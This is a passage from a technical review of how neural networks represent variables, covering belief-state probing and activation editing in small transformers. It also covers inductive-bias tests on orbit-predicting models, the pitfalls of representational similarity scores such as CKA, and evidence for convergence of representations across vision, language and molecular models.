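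Recurrent networks have to distinguish the three positions because they can't look back at earlier steps. The study trained 60 recurrent networks, LSTMs and a similar type called GRUs, with 16 to 256 units per layer. Their losses were within 0.3 per cent of the optimum, and most were far closer. Linear probes could read the effective field, as well as the time and position features, from the networks' hidden states.

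In the reverse fit, however, the time and position features accounted for only 48 to 79 per cent of the variance between states, and no layer isolated them as the transformers' attention layer did. This is compatible with the universality reported by Riechers and colleagues, who tested whether beliefs can be read from the activations, because these features can also be read from them. The theory correctly predicted which information both architectures would represent, but not whether it would form a separate stage.

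The exact loss also has the drawback that it measures how well the network fits the process, but not how it handles unfamiliar walks, because the study checked the loss on all possible sequences. There are at most 65,536 sequences of eight steps, and each transformer trained on about 179 million samples, so a lookup table could have reached the same loss. The steps also reveal the walker's position completely, so the networks never have to infer it from ambiguous evidence, which Mess3 requires.

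### Editing beliefs about interacting agents

None of these probes shows that a network uses the beliefs. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, tested whether it does by changing the beliefs. Their data come from two simple agents that respond to each other's symbols. One is a version of Mess3 that switches between two settings depending on the other agent's last symbol. The other has two hidden states.

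An observer who sees every symbol can keep a separate belief about each agent. If the two beliefs start out independent, they stay independent under Bayes' rule, because each agent's update depends only on symbols the observer has seen. In this example, the separate beliefs together have 5 free numbers, whereas a general belief about the joint system has 11. The gap grows quickly with more agents. For five Mess3-like agents that pass messages round a circle, the separate beliefs have 40 free numbers and a general joint belief has 59,048.

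A linear probe recovered both agents' beliefs from a trained four-layer transformer with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out sequences. But when the two agents swapped roles, the probe already scored at least 0.83 on the untrained transformer, presumably because the latest symbols alone determine much of the belief. Riechers and colleagues' untrained networks had given a poor fit, so a baseline measured on one process can't be assumed to hold for another.

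For the intervention, Ehrlich and colleagues fitted the activations as a sum of one linear function for each agent's belief. They then took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and changed the activations by the amount that this fit prescribed, leaving the other agent's belief alone. Bayes' rule gives the correct prediction for the new combination, even if no real sequence would produce it. The score is the fraction of the distance to this prediction that the edit covers,

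1 − D(edited output, target) / D(original output, target)

where D is the relative entropy. A score of 1 means that the edited network predicts exactly what the new beliefs imply, and 0 means that the edit had no net benefit.

In the main experiment the edits covered about 98 per cent of the distance. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave the corresponding intermediate predictions, so the network hadn't simply memorized an output for each belief. Edits worked reliably only when they came from a fit that predicted activations from beliefs. A probe fitted the other way, to predict beliefs from activations, sometimes relied on small variations that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output.

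The method didn't work for every pair of agents. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the two-state agent with another two-state process, the edits moved the output 69 to 90 per cent of the way to the target in three cases. In the fourth, they moved it further from the target, scoring −41 per cent. Preventing the edit from disturbing the other agent's belief raised this score to only 14 per cent. The beliefs overlapped in the activations about as much as in the successful cases, so overlap doesn't explain the failure, and the cause is still unknown. In these experiments, the model usually, but not always, used the beliefs that could be read linearly from its activations.

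The number of dimensions the networks use is further evidence that they keep the agents separate. With three, four or five Mess3-like agents, it took about as many principal components to capture 95 per cent of the variance in the network's activations as it did for the separate beliefs. The joint beliefs would have required 19, 52 and 124 components. The match is partly due to limited space, because the residual stream had only 120 dimensions and could not have held the full joint belief in linear form for three or more agents. With two interacting agents, either form would have fit.

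Coarse-graining made the representation less compact. If one agent's symbols are missing from the data, the observer no longer knows what the other agent was responding to, and the two beliefs become entangled. Ehrlich and colleagues built a pair of five-state agents for which 8 dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance of the optimal beliefs when all symbols are visible. Hiding either agent's symbols raises this to about 22. In the trained networks, the number rose from 16 on average to 27 or 28, with an increase in all ten comparisons. There was no consistent difference when the threshold was 80 per cent of the variance.

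Discarding variables can therefore make a system harder to describe. Decimating a square lattice has a similar effect, because each step produces new couplings. A coarse description is simpler only if the discarded variables don't carry influences between the ones that remain.

All of these networks are tiny, and the researchers knew the correct beliefs in advance. In a board game such as chess, each position corresponds to a different belief state, and Shai and colleagues point out that the resulting space would have more dimensions than a transformer's residual stream. The same is true of ordinary language. A network could represent such beliefs only in compressed form, and the theory of optimal prediction doesn't determine which parts it should discard. Shai and colleagues suggest extending the theory with rate-distortion theory, which gives the smallest possible loss of accuracy for a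 given amount of memory.

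## How architecture and training choices decide which variables appear

When a network can't keep all the information in its input, its design partly determines what it discards. Several common design choices favour the variables physicists use, whatever the data contain, so a network's variables may match those of physics because of its designer's choices and not because of what it learned.

### Physics built into the layers

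A 3×3 convolutional filter uses the same 9 weights at every site, whereas a dense layer between two 16×16 lattices has 65,536 weights. This reduction comes from assuming that only nearby sites need to be combined and that the same rule holds everywhere. If the network then averages the filter's outputs, the result is always a sum of one local function over all sites. The energy and the magnetization both have this form, so even random filters can yield them.

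Dense layers remove both assumptions, but they also change other things, such as the number of weights. The dense network in the XY experiments classified large lattices badly, possibly because it had too many weights for 64,000 training samples. For a lattice 64 sites wide, the formulas from Beach and colleagues give about 4.2 million weights for the dense network and 0.46 million for the convolutional one.

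Shuffling the sites is a cleaner control. Applying the same random permutation to every lattice in the data set moves former neighbours far apart. This preserves all the correlations but moves them to different pairs of pixels. (The surrogate data described earlier use a different permutation for each lattice.) A dense network with random initial weights has no preferred order of inputs, so on average its results should not change. A convolutional network of the same size as before can still compute the magnetization, but a 3×3 patch no longer contains the pairs it needs for the energy. If the network's match with the energy disappears, the locality came from the convolutional filter.

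Pooling layers shrink a lattice by replacing each block with one number. Average pooling over 2×2 blocks, followed by a threshold, is the same as Kadanoff's majority vote, except when there are ties. Even before training, average pooling weakens short-wavelength patterns more than long ones. One round multiplies the amplitude of a wave along one axis of the lattice by cos(π/λ), where λ is the wavelength in sites. This leaves 98 per cent of the amplitude of a wave 16 sites long, 71 per cent for one 4 sites long, and nothing for an alternating pattern. Max pooling, which Beach and colleagues used, keeps the largest value in each block. Applied directly to random spins, it would turn 15 out of 16 blocks up on average, so it is a poor imitation of RG. A control experiment would train the network without pooling, at full resolution, and check whether the same variable appears.

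A narrow middle layer favours directions of large variance, as the Ising autoencoders showed. Beach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which principal component analysis and variational autoencoders, a probabilistic kind of autoencoder, identified the magnetization of the XY model. Principal component analysis could not detect the separation of vortex pairs, even when given vortex maps. Subtracting most of each lattice's average spin removes the magnetization's advantage. Rescaling all the waves that make up a lattice to equal variance removes every pattern's advantage.

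Adding a bias doesn't always produce the intended variable. Beach and colleagues added a loss term to push their vortex layer's outputs towards whole numbers, but the outputs clustered near zero.

In sequence models, the context window limits how much of the past a summary can use, so a network given two steps can't average over a hundred. Training with several window lengths controls for this, and experiments on planetary orbits show how much the length can matter.

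### Testing what a network finds easy to learn

Physicists describe planetary orbits in two ways. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and his laws also apply beyond planetary motion.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has made the same step from Kepler to Newton. They did not look for a variable in its activations. Their inductive bias probe tests how the network extrapolates when it learns something new from a few examples:

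1. Postulate a state, meaning a rule φ that assigns every input x to a state φ(x).
2. Generate many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state. If there are finitely many states, each gets a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set D, which gives a prediction function m_D.
4. Compare the predictions of all the copies on inputs they were not trained on.

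Many extrapolations are consistent with the postulated state, so accuracy is not the measure. Vafa and colleagues use two scores instead:

R-IB = P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

The first measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and the second, D-IB, measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states. A network that gives the same answer to every input gets a perfect score on the first but fails the second. With random labels, two different states share a label half of the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of about one half. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

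They applied the probe to two simple domains. In the first, which they call a lattice, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the state is its position. In the second, the inputs are moves from the board game Othello, and the state is the board. After training on next-token prediction, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99 per cent of the time. The table gives R-IB and then D-IB for five positions on the line. "Untrained" networks had the same fine-tuning but started from random weights.

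| Network | Line, untrained | Line, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

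Mamba and its successor are state-space models, which, like recurrent networks, carry a running summary forward. On the line, both kinds of network scored higher than the transformer, and all networks' scores fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, training lowered D-IB for every architecture. The transformer respected states as well with random weights as it did after training, so architecture accounts for part of these scores. Like linear probe results, they should be compared with an untrained baseline.

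Networks more often confused two states that allowed the same legal next moves. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. The three inner positions on the line also allow the same moves, with the same probabilities, so separating them near the output does little to help a network predict the next token.

The scores also don't measure some of what training achieves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks to output which player has more pieces on the board. The transformer's accuracy was 96 per cent with pretraining and 75 per cent without, although pretraining had not improved either of its scores for Othello.

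### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) and treated every bin as a token. Half of the sequences recorded positions weekly and half every six months. The network predicted held-out positions with an R² above 0.9999.

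The postulated Newtonian state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Because this state is continuous, the probe compares the distance between the network's predictions for two inputs with the distance between the predictions of an oracle given the state directly. In 100 fine-tuning runs on linear functions of the state, these distances agreed poorly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

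Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force and used symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas, to summarize its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Five samples of predictions gave five formulas:

| Sample | Recovered law |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
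| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of them don't contain the distance. Given the true state, a simple nearest-neighbour method led to the correct law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The results may show only that no short formula fits its predictions. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the search probably returned whatever formula fit the noise in each sample.

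The test is also slightly unfair to a network that has learned only what prediction requires. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass cancels out of the planet's motion and so can hardly be inferred from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two labelled forces from every test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be inferred from the motion. The recovered law was F ∝ m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance but is still wrong. In a separate test on our solar system, they removed the masses altogether by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, and the predicted forces were still poor.

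### What tokens do to space

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the experiment's design, starting with the tokens. Each bin begins as a random list of numbers, so the network must learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a bin's position from these lists with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit mapped through the probe breaks up into four fuzzy clouds.

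Liu and colleagues measured how such a map forms in small transformers trained on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the lists of numbers longer helped very little.

They call the poor map a deal breaker, because a network can't compute a distance without knowing where things are. But a network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must have recovered most of the spatial information somewhere. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbital experiment with a transformer of the same size and found the force represented in its tenth layer. A linear probe on the frozen activations predicted forces in 50 unfamiliar test sets with a correlation of 0.91, compared with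 0.45 for the same probe on the raw inputs. After full fine-tuning, as in the inductive bias probe, the correlation was 0.05.

Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning erased the variable it was meant to reveal. All the fine-tuning orbits were around a star of one solar mass, and training on them weakened the units that tracked speed and radius but left those that tracked mass intact. The similarity (CKA) between the deep layers before and after fine-tuning fell below 0.2.

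This weakens the claim that the transformer knew nothing about forces, but it doesn't overturn Vafa and colleagues' finding. A linear probe tests whether a variable is present, while their method tests whether gradient descent uses it when labels are scarce, so both results can hold for the same network. The probe still had an average error of 24.5 per cent, and the orbital comparison did not include an untrained network, so random features may account for some of the probe's success.

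Tokens also create a problem that a better map wouldn't solve, because each one represents a bin about 0.014 AU wide. In one week, the sun's gravity shifts the Earth by roughly one bin from the straight line it would otherwise follow, and Neptune by about a thousandth of a bin. A few successive tokens therefore contain almost no information about the force on an outer planet. The network has to combine many positions, which favours fitting the whole orbit.

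### Two steps or a hundred

Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates. Small errors fed back into later predictions until planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. At the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens for every amount of training data. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens when data were plentiful, which explains why Vafa and colleagues had preferred tokens.

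Even then, the force appeared cleanly only after Liu and colleagues shortened the context. They trained networks on one planet orbiting a fixed sun, with the strength of gravity always set to 1, and probed every layer for two sets of variables. The table gives the approximate R² in the best layer.

| Context | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 steps | 0.9 | 0.998 |

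Intermediate lengths gave intermediate scores. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian one predicted the orbits more accurately.

A standard formula for simulating motion shows why a short context favours the force. If r_t is the position at step t and Δt the time between steps, then

r_(t+1) ≈ 2r_t − r_(t−1) + Δt² F(r_t).

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the inputs. The force is the only part the network has to compute non-linearly, so it makes sense for the force to be easy to read out. But the network can't be using this formula alone, because the data include orbits that pass within 0.1 units of the sun. There, with Δt = 0.2, the last term would be 4 units, forty times the planet's distance from the sun.

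Liu and colleagues also don't report a baseline from an untrained network, which is needed to interpret the high score for force. Because gravity has the same strength in every example, the force depends only on the current position, which is part of the input. Even an untrained network could therefore make some of the force linearly readable.

### One orbit in two forms

The two networks' variables describe the same orbit. Take a planet at (1, 0) moving at velocity (0, 1.2). With gravity set to 1, the half-length a of the ellipse satisfies

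1/a = 2/r − v²

where r is the distance from the sun and v the speed. This gives a = 1.79. A similar formula gives the eccentricity, 0.44, and shows that the planet is at its closest point to the sun. Conversely, someone who knows the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the direction of travel can recover the velocity. Position and velocity on the one hand, and ellipse and place on the other, are therefore two forms of one sufficient statistic. The force alone is not sufficient, because it leaves out the velocity, and neither is the ellipse alone, because it leaves out where the planet is.

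The information theories treat such re-encodings as equivalent, so by their standard a difference in encoding does not mean that the networks failed to converge. Only the linear probe is sensitive to this difference. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, similarly treats a curve fitted to a planet's path across the sky as encoding the planet's orbital parameters.

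*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on positions and velocities whose internal oscillations matched Kepler's relation between an orbit's frequency and size, f ∝ a^(−3/2), with a fitted exponent of −1.4991. This is weak evidence of learning, because the planet's coordinates oscillate at the same frequency, so any representation that tracks them would show the same relation.

The form still matters to anyone trying to find a concept inside a network. A researcher looking only for a force direction would get a much better result from the two-step network than from the more accurate one. The forms could also lead to different behaviour outside the training data. If the sun's mass doubled halfway through a sequence, a two-step network would need to register a change in the path's local curvature, while a network that fits one ellipse to a hundred positions would mix data from before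 and after the change. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian form to generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but they describe this as speculation.

### Confound or part of the theory

Besides shortening the context, changing the geometry also helps. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested this while keeping the tokens and a long context. In forecasts of 128 steps, the mean squared position error fell from 1.08 to 0.20 AU² when the network predicted positions relative to the star, and to 0.06 AU² when they also added a module that works from the distances and relative motion between bodies. A general-purpose module with almost the same number of weights did worse in four of five paired runs on rotated orbits, so the added weights alone don't explain the gain.

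The networks were also fine-tuned on 25 force labels per orbit. The average cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces was 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for one with relative coordinates and an extra objective, predicting how a body's representation changes from one step to the next. These cosines correspond to angles of roughly 70 and 57 degrees, with only one pretraining run per design. The module that reduced position error didn't improve every physical measure. With it, angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more than with relative coordinates alone.

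One response is to exclude any variable that depends on a particular filter, coordinate system or context window, because Wentworth's hypothesis concerns a wide variety of learners. By this standard, a linearly readable force is not a natural abstraction, because it becomes less readable as the context grows. For the orbits, the only natural abstraction may be the information needed to predict them.

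The opposite response starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Vafa and colleagues cite as a motivation for their probe. No learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over every function that could have produced the data. A network without inductive bias would therefore not generalize at all, and making its layers dense only replaces one bias with another. Physicists rely on the same kind of assumption. Kadanoff grouped neighbouring spins into blocks and applied one rule to every block, much as a convolutional layer applies one filter to every patch of its input. It is therefore unreasonable to require that a network have no locality bias when the theory being tested derives abstractions from locality.

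The second position is more workable if the theory specifies the biases it relies on before the experiment and predicts what happens when they change. Liu and colleagues did this for the short context, since Newton's equation needs only two successive positions, but the ellipses surprised them. A theory of prediction that accounted for noise could have predicted the ellipses. With noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, the level that gave the best forecasts, a velocity estimated from two positions 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.7 in each direction, while a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1. A network with a longer context can reduce this error by combining many positions, and the ellipse suits this because it stays the same from one step to the next.

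## Comparing representations across architectures

The Newtonian and Keplerian networks were both transformers, but the natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that networks with very different designs will learn the same variables. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that if a natural latent exists, any two networks whose activations mediate between distant parts of the data must both contain it. Agreement between similar networks is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because it may come from their shared design.

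### Designing the comparison

A direct test would be to train a dense network, a convolutional network and a transformer to predict a distant region of a critical Ising lattice from a single block. Each network would have to compress the block into one number before making its prediction. After training, the experimenter would plot one network's number against another's for the same blocks. If an invertible map relates the two, the points should lie close to a single rising or falling curve. A second plot would compare each number with the edge-weighted magnetization that RSMI predicts, since the networks could all encode the same variable without it being the predicted one.

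Networks being compared need to reach the same loss, or a difference in performance could be mistaken for an effect of architecture. That loss also has to be low. If the Ising autoencoders were compared when they had learned only the magnetization, their agreement would reveal little about what they learned later. The transformers and recurrent networks in the grid-walk experiments met both conditions, and both types of network contained the predicted numbers. The dense and convolutional networks trained on the XY model did not reach similar accuracy on large lattices, so they don't allow such a comparison.

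An invertible map is weaker evidence when the layers are wide, because two layers that each preserve the whole lattice are related by such a map even before training. For a stricter test, experimenters can allow only linear maps, fit them in both directions, test them on new lattices and repeat the procedure with untrained copies of the networks.

Model stitching feeds an input through the first layers of one network, applies a fitted linear map, and passes the result to the later layers of another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) describes a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

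### What similarity scores ignore

Most studies compute a similarity score instead. CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Like CKA, it ignores rotations, and its normalized form also ignores uniform scaling. Neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that changing distances without changing their order leaves every input's nearest neighbours the same but can lower CKA.

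The theories identify variables only up to an invertible map, and none of these scores is invariant under all such maps. Suppose one network has two units, one for the energy and one for the magnetization, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A second network has the same units but multiplies the energy by ten. The networks contain the same information, but the CKA between them is only 0.71.

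Two networks that share very little can score higher. Suppose each has a unit for the magnetization with variance 9, plus nine other units with variance 1. The nine in the first network are unrelated to the nine in the second. With many samples, the scores are:

- CKA is 81/90 = 0.90.
- The Procrustes similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations after the best rotation, is 9/18 = 0.50.
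- Neighbour overlap is about 0.04 for 1,000 lattices and k = 10, if all the units have bell-shaped distributions. Chance is 0.01.

CKA is so high in the example because it squares variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA's sensitivity to a change in one principal component depends on the square of that component's variance, whereas the sensitivity of a measure closely related to Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself. The magnetization accounts for half of the variance in each network but nearly all of the sum of squared variances. Subtracting the part of each unit's activation that the magnetization predicts lowers CKA to zero.

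Any report of high CKA between Ising networks should therefore include the score after this subtraction, as well as the score of untrained copies.

### The score of unrelated networks

A similarity score must also be compared with a null value, the score the same analysis gives for unrelated networks. For CKA, this value can be far from zero. If two networks with d units each produce pure noise for n inputs, the expected score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates the effect with random matrices of 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns. A debiased version of CKA correctly shows no similarity.

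Experiments on lattices can largely avoid this problem, because samples are cheap. With 256 units and 100,000 lattices, the null value is about 0.003.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies a second source of inflation. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons. The best chance score tends to rise with the number of comparisons, so deeper networks look more alike.

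Their correction shuffles the inputs of one network, so that its activations for one image are paired with the other network's activations for a different image. It then repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max[0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)].

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

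This correction would not change the magnetization example much, because the two networks do share information about magnetization and their score is far above chance. A restricted shuffle that swaps only lattices with nearly the same magnetization would work better, because it raises the null value to about 0.90 and lowers the calibrated score to about zero. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for another reason, to keep the calibration valid when samples come in groups, as Ising lattices sampled at several temperatures do.

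### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In the best-known claim of convergence outside physics, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato, who compared the things we perceive to shadows of an ideal reality.

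Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found more similar representations among models that did well on a range of visual tasks. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

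They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also derive a candidate for the shared representation. Imagine a world in which images and sentences each correspond one-to-one with events. A network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs should then measure the similarity of a and b, up to a constant, by

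log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))].

The average of this quantity over all pairs is the mutual information, so the proposal is related to RSMI. However, the proposal assumes that images and text contain the same information, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They tested it on colours and found that co-occurrences in images and in text gave roughly the same arrangement.

Most of the evidence measures how much networks agree and gives little information about which variable they agree on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the shared representation would be. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), scores based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. Energy and magnetization are hard to tell apart in Ising data for the same reason. Physics-based theories do at least specify the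 variable in advance.

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models with their correction applied, using 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

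Even this agreement depends on how many inputs are searched for neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 queries but enlarged the searched collection to 15 million images and captions. With k = 10 neighbours, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between two models of the same modality remained stable. In a large collection, a query's nearest neighbours in a vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model may be captions about the same make of car.

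The overlap also stayed stable when k scaled with the collection at 1 per cent of its size, or 150,000 neighbours for 15 million images. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

The representations share coarse structure but differ in detail, as one would hope if learners converge on the variables that survive coarse-graining. This result is compatible with the theories but doesn't test them, because the shared structure consists of categories such as cars, which nobody has derived from RG or shown to be natural latents.

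You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, asked whether the agreement is only local. For each model they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also rose with model size. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of exp(−|ln(ratio of distances)|/τ), where τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a 10 per cent mismatch reduces the weight to 0.39. The calibrated scores fell to 35 to 39 per cent of their original values at this setting, and to about 6 per cent at τ = 0.01. A stricter criterion inevitably lowers the scores, but the rise with model size also flattened.

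Shi and colleagues dispute parts of both results. About 88 per cent of the shared tree links in their data joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats a local measurement. They also found that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove a trend, because the chance level of that maximum grows with the number of directions in which the activations vary. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, the trend kept its sign after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges, but the evidence for shared neighbours at a coarse level has held up better.

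### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are closer to the systems that the theories describe. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take molecules written as strings of characters as input, some take protein sequences or structures, and others, called interatomic potentials, predict energies and forces from atomic positions. The data were small molecules (QM9), larger molecules (OMol25), two sets of inorganic materials (OMat24 and sAlex) and proteins. The main similarity score was a version of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are among each other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models.

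String-based and position-based models of small molecules had more similar representations than any pair of language and vision models in the 2024 study. For the materials in OMat24, models with lower energy errors had representations closer to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Most models also needed a similar number of dimensions to describe their activations, about 5 for QM9 and 10 for OMat24. This is weaker evidence of similarity, since two networks can use the same number of variables without using the same ones.

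Edamadaka and colleagues included a random baseline but did not calibrate their scores by shuffling. Chance agreement is probably a minor problem, because they used 50,000 structures for most comparisons and only each model's last hidden layer. Shared inputs are a bigger concern. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), which compares two potentials on 30,005 atoms, notes that both receive the atomic numbers, so agreement that only reflects the periodic table is not learned convergence. Chemical composition could inflate scores for materials just as magnetization does for lattices. Shuffling only among structures with the same composition would show how much of the agreement composition does not explain.

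Shared training data is another explanation. Most of the position-based models were trained on OMat24, as was UMA Medium, which would make them both more accurate on that dataset and more similar to UMA Medium. But shared data can't explain the whole trend, because larger models within a family were also more similar to UMA Medium than smaller ones.

One result counts against a simple link between accuracy and convergence. The model MACE-OFF was accurate on QM9, but its representations were unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a local optimum that doesn't generalize, and they cite a broader benchmark on which another model, Orb V3, does much better. Their interpretation needs this independent evidence, because if alignment with other models were the only test of whether a model is good, no accurate outlier could count against convergence.

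Models can also have highly similar representations when they perform poorly. Nearly all models performed poorly on the larger molecules in OMol25, which were unlike most models' training data. Yet by global measures, their representations of these molecules were more similar than their representations of familiar materials, apparently because the models had lost the same information.

### Separating the possible causes

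The same study separates the effect of training data from that of architecture. Models with the eSEN architecture trained on OMat24 were closer to EquiformerV2 models trained on the same data than to eSEN models trained on other data. On OMol25 the pattern reversed, and models grouped by architecture. Fine-tuned models aren't independent learners either, because *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) finds that their features still strongly reflect the original training.

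For vision models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found clusters that matched the training objective, with no clear grouping by architecture or size. But only the models trained on images with text used the largest data sets, so objective and data were partly confounded.

Researchers who train their own networks on lattices can vary one factor at a time:

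| Possible cause of agreement | Comparison | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared samples | Train each network on its own simulated lattices | Agreement falls |
| Shared architecture | Compare dense, convolutional and attention-based networks | Agreement only within a type |
| Shared inputs | Compare untrained copies | Agreement before training |
| Shared objective | Label phases, reconstruct lattices or predict distant regions | Agreement only within a task |
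| Structure of the system | Replace the Ising model with dimers | The shared variable changes as predicted |

The last comparison is the most informative for the theories. If networks with different architectures all represented the magnetization on Ising lattices and the electric field on dimers, a preference for simple averages could not explain both results. The training objective may well prevent this outcome, as it did in the small RBM trained on noisy dimers.

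## Tests where the relevant variables are not known in advance

Nobody can list in advance the relevant variables for photographs, English text or the networks that process them, although physicists can do so for Ising and dimer lattices. Researchers instead build artificial data whose levels of abstraction they know, change the statistics of real data, or coarse-grain the trained network and check a number that the theory predicts.

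### A grammar with random rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini et al., 2024) introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates strings of symbols from a label. Each of n_c classes can be written as any of m groups of s symbols from an alphabet of v. Each of those symbols can in turn be written as any of m groups of s lower-level symbols. After L levels the string has s^L symbols, and the network has to name the class from the string alone. The rules are random but fixed for the whole data set, and no two symbols share a group.

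The m groups that stand for the same symbol are synonyms. The right way to coarse-grain a string is to replace each group with the symbol it stands for. Averaging the symbols doesn't do this, because the rules are random. The test therefore avoids a weakness of the Ising tests, where the predicted variables are simple sums.

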